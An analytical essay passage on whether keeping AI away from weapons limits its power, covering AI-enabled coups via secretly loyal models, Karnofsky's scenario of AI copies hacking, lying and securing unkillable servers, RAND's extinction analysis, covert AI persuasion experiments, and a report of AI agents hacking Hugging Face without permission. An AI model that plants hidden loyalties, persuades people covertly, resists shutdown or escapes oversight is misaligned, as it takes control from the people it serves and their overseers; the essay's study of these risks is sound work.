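A government can change suppliers in months, but it can't quickly replace an army. In August 1991, Soviet officials trying to seize power wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got inside and voted to end it. South Korea's Constitutional Court later said the vote was possible partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

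A few refusals may not be enough, because disobedience protects people only if it spreads faster than leaders can find replacements. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government imprisoned him and sent the army in under other officers, and the soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

Automation makes replacements easier to find. Suppose a president needs 20,000 soldiers to occupy his own capital. He can't check each one's loyalty, and they have friends and relatives among the people they would have to shoot. If 200 technicians could run an equivalent force of drones and ground robots, he could choose all 200 himself. He would have removed most of the people who might refuse, even if a human had to approve every shot.

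### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025 by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than humans would let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. This could happen even if the AI had no goals of its own and did exactly what its owner wanted.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to design weapons, hack computers and plan strategy until nobody could resist.

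To prevent such coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, test their models for secret loyalties, and give several independent groups access to their best systems. They want governments to supervise developers, set principles for how the state may use AI, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one provider. If two companies supplied a country's military robots and one planted a secret loyalty in its own, that loyalty would affect only part of the force.

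As long as drone swarms depend on human crews, those crews can refuse to take part in a coup. A conspirator would also have to hide his plans from the engineers and officers who build and test the machines. These obstacles are good reason to doubt that anyone could stage such a coup soon, but they get weaker as AI takes over more of the engineering and maintenance.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. Giving more groups access to a powerful model makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also gives thieves and terrorists more chances to get hold of the model. Buying from several suppliers may cost more than buying from one, and an army in a hurry may not want to make the suppliers' systems work together.

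A harder problem is what a military AI should do when it receives an unlawful order. If it always obeys, it removes the check that soldiers provide. If its makers train it to refuse, someone has to define which orders are unlawful, and the AI has to apply that definition in situations they did not foresee. It might refuse a lawful order during a battle. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the government later cited the episode in court. A government that objected so strongly to limits in a contract would probably resist buying weapons that could disobey it.

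Training military AI to refuse also complicates the restraint argument, because it would give the machine a kind of veto. A limited veto seems safer than obedience without exceptions, since a robot that wrongly refuses to fire on a crowd does less harm than one that wrongly fires. But the veto would be unreliable if the AI had goals of its own, because it could obey the law in every test and then refuse an order to shut down.

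### Why a ruler might want machines

Soldiers' freedom to refuse orders protects citizens from their rulers, which is why some people most want to keep it and some rulers most want to replace soldiers with machines. Each incident like the one in Seoul gives the next president who plans to stay in office unlawfully a stronger reason to prefer robots.

But soldiers are an unreliable check. Armies have overthrown many elected governments, and soldiers have often obeyed orders to kill civilians. A democracy might be safer if its weapons could not be used against its parliament than if it depended on its generals' good intentions. However, its ruler would have to accept weapons bound by law rather than by his orders.

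Some rulers might accept such machines because they don't know who will control them next. A president who expects to lose power has a selfish reason to stop his successor from using a robot army against him. Legislators from both parties have the same reason. This reason is strongest before anyone owns such an army, so rules would be easier to agree on now than after one leader has an advantage.

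### What voters think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries between late January and early March 2026. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with 4 as the midpoint. The table gives average ratings for four of the countries. It lists three non-lethal uses, then three lethal ones, with each group ordered from least to most automated.

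| Use of AI | US | UK | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.99 | 4.71 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attacks during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
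| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

In all nine countries, people were least comfortable with the fully autonomous lethal system. This is good evidence that the public sees removing human control over killing as different from other uses of AI. But the average rating for that system fell below the midpoint only in Britain, and people mostly accepted AI that helps choose targets.

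In the same survey, Americans' average agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7. Yet they gave the system that kills without human intervention 4.31, slightly above the midpoint. The wording may explain part of the gap, because the survey described a "defense system" that destroys "enemy units", and some people may have imagined a gun shooting at missiles or empty vehicles. If so, a government could win support for an autonomous weapon by describing it as a defence.

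Jungherr and colleagues also looked for attitudes that predicted support across the six uses. Support was 0.45 points higher for each extra point on a seven-point scale of belief in AI's benefits to society, and 0.17 points higher for each extra point on a scale of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy did not clearly predict overall support (−0.01). It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system, with a standardised effect of −0.17, but belief in AI's benefits was still about four times as strong a predictor.

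People who saw greater dangers in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point on the scale of risks. If the restraint argument were right, we would expect the opposite. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think their own country needs a dangerous technology because its enemies will have it. Alternatively, people who follow AI closely may see both its benefits and its risks as large. Respondents answered the survey only once, so it can't separate these explanations or show that one attitude causes another. The result does suggest that alarming the public about AI won't necessarily turn people against military AI.

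Polls with more direct wording find firmer opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 American adults in March. It found that 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, and only 29% thought AI weapons should ever decide by themselves to kill someone. The 75% figure probably overstates the public's commitment, because the group campaigns for limits on AI and few people would say they oppose "meaningful human judgment".

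The American public was also more sympathetic to Anthropic than the government was. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, reports that 53% of 1,976 adults would let AI companies rule out uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% thought companies must give the military full access. ITIF ran the poll on 25 February, and the government still imposed the ban two days later. Voters rarely choose a president for his policy on AI contracts, so he can ignore a majority like this with little political risk.

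Voters may also pay less attention to wars that machines fight. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that the public at home accepts war more easily when machines replace soldiers. Families of dead soldiers have often led opposition to wars, and fewer families would lose someone if machines did the fighting.

### If a rival goes first

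Opposition to AI weapons falls when people imagine that other countries already have them. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, 39% supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% (Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). A 2018 Brookings Institution survey found that support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% in a similar comparison.

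These surveys asked about developing weapons, which is a smaller step than letting them attack without approval. People might want their country to have such weapons to deter an enemy but still want a person to authorise each strike. Nobody seems to have published a survey that tells people a rival has stopped requiring human approval and then asks whether their own country should do the same. Such a survey would be the best test of whether public opposition to delegation could withstand competitive pressure.

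An experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China came closer to a real military choice by varying what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about targeting risks affected support in all four countries, but the type of enemy made no significant difference (Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*). The public may therefore respond more to evidence that a weapon makes mistakes than to who the enemy is, so this kind of opposition could fade as the weapons become more accurate.

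### What lawmakers have done

A law can bind every company and every branch of the armed forces at once, which no single supplier can do. So far, American lawmakers have mostly asked for information. Under the defence act for fiscal 2025, the Pentagon must report to Congress each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports could help legislators notice a dangerous trend, but they don't prevent the Pentagon from fielding anything. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are still in a Pentagon directive, which the government can rewrite without a vote.

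In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would write limits much like Anthropic's into law, which would address the complaint that an unelected company was setting them. But the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber of Congress.

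Other governments have done little more. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, and the Geneva talks may not produce a binding agreement.

Congress could also refuse to pay for autonomous weapons. But the armed forces can change a drone's software after delivery, so Congress would have to set conditions on how they use the drones and give someone access to the software and records needed to check that they comply.

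## Whether an AI must be given control to gain power

Even if every government banned autonomous weapons and officers checked each target properly, the restraint argument would still depend on its fifth premise, that an AI denied control will stay limited in power. People have often gained power that nobody granted them. Thieves steal money, spies recruit officials, and rebels with few weapons have captured government arsenals. If an AI could do similar things, refusing to connect it to missiles would block only one of its routes to power.

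### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, described these other routes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He asked what would happen if a great many AIs, each about as capable as a skilled remote worker, cooperated to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they might turn against people.

In Karnofsky's account, the danger comes from the number of copies an AI could run. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 calculations and that a copy would need 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run the model for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. The copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and have skills like those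 of highly paid programmers, scientists and traders. They could earn money, rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on the same machines.

The figure depends a lot on how much computation training takes. If developers reached the same level with 10^26 calculations, that much computation would run only about 32,000 copies for a year, roughly the staff of one large company. But developers can use more computers than a single training run needs, and would profit from running as many copies as they could sell, so a smaller training run might not mean fewer AIs.

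Karnofsky thinks AIs without bodies could make money by trading or inventing things, recruit people through promises, threats or lies, and break into computers. People could still switch off the AIs' servers, so the AIs would first need servers that people couldn't shut down. He expects a large population of AIs to find a way to get them, though he calls his examples speculative and doesn't rely on any one of them.

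Karnofsky also considers a world in which cautious people run advanced AI on only a tiny share of their computers. A single AI that broke out could then copy itself onto other machines and would have few AIs to compete with. He considers this in many ways more dangerous than a world full of AIs, and describes it with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Keeping AI away from weapons does not by itself secure a data centre, though a society careful enough to ration AI would probably guard its computers better too.

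Many readers object that competing AIs would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that they wouldn't if they all had goals different from people's and were willing to cooperate. That is a large assumption. Copies of one model might cooperate easily, but rival companies train their models differently, and people could use some models to hunt for others that had escaped. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares them to those before a revolution, when people can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of winning.

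OpenAI's agents already took the first step on one of these routes when they hacked Hugging Face without permission. However, nobody has reported that they were trying to take power, and people discovered the break-in. An AI that wanted lasting power would have to keep what it took after people started looking for it.

### Playing against a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. They compare a conflict with it to a game of chess against the best computer program. A human player can't predict the program's moves but can be confident that it will win. They reason that people likewise shouldn't feel safe just because they can't think of how a superintelligence would defeat them.

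But chess players start with equal forces. A world champion with only a king can't beat a beginner with a full set of pieces. People would start this conflict with all the armies, factories and power stations, and much of the disagreement about the fifth premise is over how far intelligence can make up for such a disadvantage.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, refusing to connect a superintelligence to weapons comes too late, because the decision that matters is whether to build it. They want an international ban on doing so. A ban would also require restraint, but earlier, and from AI companies more than from generals.

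Other researchers who fear extinction think it could come quickly or slowly. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an account of a fast takeover. He thinks humanity's disempowerment and extinction by either path could be more likely than not.

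### RAND's three scenarios

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could overcome the physical obstacles to killing everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate. RAND, an American research organisation that specialises in national security, published the report. Its first author, Michael Vermeer, explained the findings in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

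People are hard to wipe out because there are billions of them, spread across the world. RAND concluded that even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000, and the AI would then have to find and kill isolated groups. Extreme heating could make the planet uninhabitable, but it would require so much industrial production that it would be hard to hide.

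The RAND researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launch systems or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide the plan for long enough
- the ability to survive without people to maintain it

They thought developers might build an AI with all of these, even by accident, so they didn't call extinction impossible. According to The Sociable's summary of the report, AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause great devastation if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

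This supports the restraint argument, since people can refuse an AI access to launch systems and chemical plants. Until robots can run power stations, an AI would also need people to keep its electricity on. But extinction is a much higher bar than gaining power, as it was in the 2022 forecasting tournament. RAND's reasons for thinking some people would survive don't show that people would stay in charge.

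Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the related criticism that an AI could take control of humanity first and then kill people at its own pace. The AI could order one part of the population to kill another, as human rulers have done with simple weapons. This is a good reply to the claim that killing everyone would be too difficult. But it assumes that the AI already has control, and the fifth premise is about whether an AI could gain it.

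Much of the literature gives little detail about that stage. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure or politics. They left out books and blogs, so they didn't assess Karnofsky or Yudkowsky and Soares directly.

### Obstacles outside the computer

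Even a brilliant plan has no effect until someone or something carries it out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast it transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They reject the view that a superintelligence would simply overcome such obstacles.

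They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. Gaining power is also open-ended, and it involves opponents who adapt, so an AI that could prove a hard theorem might still be bad at running a conspiracy.

However, some of these obstacles would slow an AI less than they slow a company. A drug company waits for clinical trials because the law requires them, but an AI trying to seize power might ignore the law. It would still need electricity, spare parts and people or robots to do physical work. These needs would limit it more dependably than regulations, but they will protect people less as companies automate more factories and warehouses.

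Stolen money would be useful to an AI only if people sold it what it needed. The $6.3 billion stolen from Binance is less than 1% of what the United States spends on its armed forces each year. A buyer with that much money would still need bases, soldiers and suppliers to assemble an army, and some of those people would ask questions. An AI might not need its own army, though, if it could take over weapons someone else had built or find a cheaper way to threaten people.

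Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society to rely only on making those models safe. They call resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence. Backup systems and well-guarded networks would limit an AI that had gained power even though people had refused to give it control.

### Experiments on persuasion

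An AI could get around many of these obstacles by persuading people to help, and researchers can test that ability fairly safely. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

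AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours each, and four of them had been world champions. It moved opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers recruited from a fundraising firm.

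The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

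Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for their own everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinion on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinion by 21 points, measured immediately afterwards.

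Lack of opportunity only partly explains the covert chatbot's weak result. About 40% of its users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage one. On a broader scale of attitudes to basic income, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If that effect came entirely from the 60% who encountered the subject, it was about 0.057 among them, less than a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. A few passing remarks apparently persuade people much less than a discussion devoted to the subject.

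*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in studies of AI hasn't appeared in the real world, although any political campaign or intelligence agency could use it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) also suggests that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than the studies indicate. The two papers are reassuring, but their case is incomplete because a successful covert campaign might go unnoticed.

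### From voters to generals

Persuading an official to hand over weapons would be much harder than changing a volunteer's mind about a policy or getting part of a £1 bonus. A general who gave an AI control of missiles would risk his career and many lives. He would usually need approval from other people, some of whom would look for flaws. The process could take months, long enough for the effect of one conversation to fade.

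Suppose an AI had to persuade six officials and had a 30% chance with each. If their decisions were independent, the chance of persuading all six would be 0.3^6, or about 0.07%. But if all six relied on a briefing written by the same AI, their decisions would be correlated, and the chance could be much closer to 30%.

An AI adviser would also have an opportunity that the covert chatbot lacked, because an officer choosing a targeting system would ask about targeting systems, whereas many people never discuss basic income with a chatbot. In a smaller experiment that resembles this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to be balanced or to present social media more positively. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A biased adviser might therefore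 influence what an army buys or how much it trusts a system, even if the adviser could never persuade a general to give up command.

An AI that didn't need official approval, only helpers, could ask many people for help. If one person in 1,000 would agree, an AI that approached 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. But if one in 100 would report it to the authorities, it would almost certainly be reported long before it had approached them all. Helpers also have only the access their jobs give them, so a clerk, for example, couldn't launch a missile.

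The experiments tested arguments, but Karnofsky's AIs could also use bribes and threats. Criminals and spies use both to recruit people, so an AI with money might not need to be unusually persuasive. No experiment has measured how often an AI could succeed this way.

### How much refusal is worth

The value of refusing to give an AI control depends on how likely it is to gain power anyway. Let *q* be the probability that people grant an AI control of weapons or vital systems, and *r* the probability that an AI denied control gains equivalent power anyway. The total probability that it gains such power is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. The table uses illustrative numbers because nobody has measured either probability.

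| | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| *q* = 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

If *r* is 0.2, halving the chance of a grant from 0.3 to 0.15 cuts the total from 0.44 to 0.32. If *r* is 0.8, the same halving cuts the total only from 0.86 to 0.83. These are probabilities of an AI gaining power, not of catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that *r* is close to 1 for a superintelligence, because it would find a route that people had failed to block. Karnofsky's argument implies a high *r* even for AIs of roughly human ability, if there are enough of them and they cooperate. If either argument is right, refusing to give AIs control of weapons achieves little unless people also prevent such AIs from being built or from escaping.

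In Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology, an AI's power depends on what people and institutions let it do, which implies a low *r*. RAND's findings also suggest a low *r* for extinction, since an AI would need physical systems and human help to cause it, but they are less informative about other kinds of takeover.

The "dominance doctrine" that Amadori and colleagues describe combines parts of both views. Its supporters expect advanced AI to invent weapons that could defeat every existing army, but they also expect its operators to keep it under control, so they would put *r* low. They worry mainly about which country's leaders will have that power.

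The evidence supports a low *r* for today's systems. They can break into some computers and change some opinions, but no AI is known to have used these abilities to gain lasting power over people. This is much weaker evidence about future systems, and *r* will probably rise as AI improves and robots do more physical work. If *r* rose from 0.2 to 0.8, cutting *q* from 0.3 to 0.15 would help only a quarter as much as it would at 0.2.

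People can also lower *r*, for example by securing data centres, limiting the access they already give to AI agents, and preparing to shut down systems that misbehave. If *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.8, halving only *q* leaves the total at 0.83, but halving both lowers it to 0.49. Fear of AI might lead people to lower both, although a government could easily ban autonomous weapons and still leave its computers badly protected.
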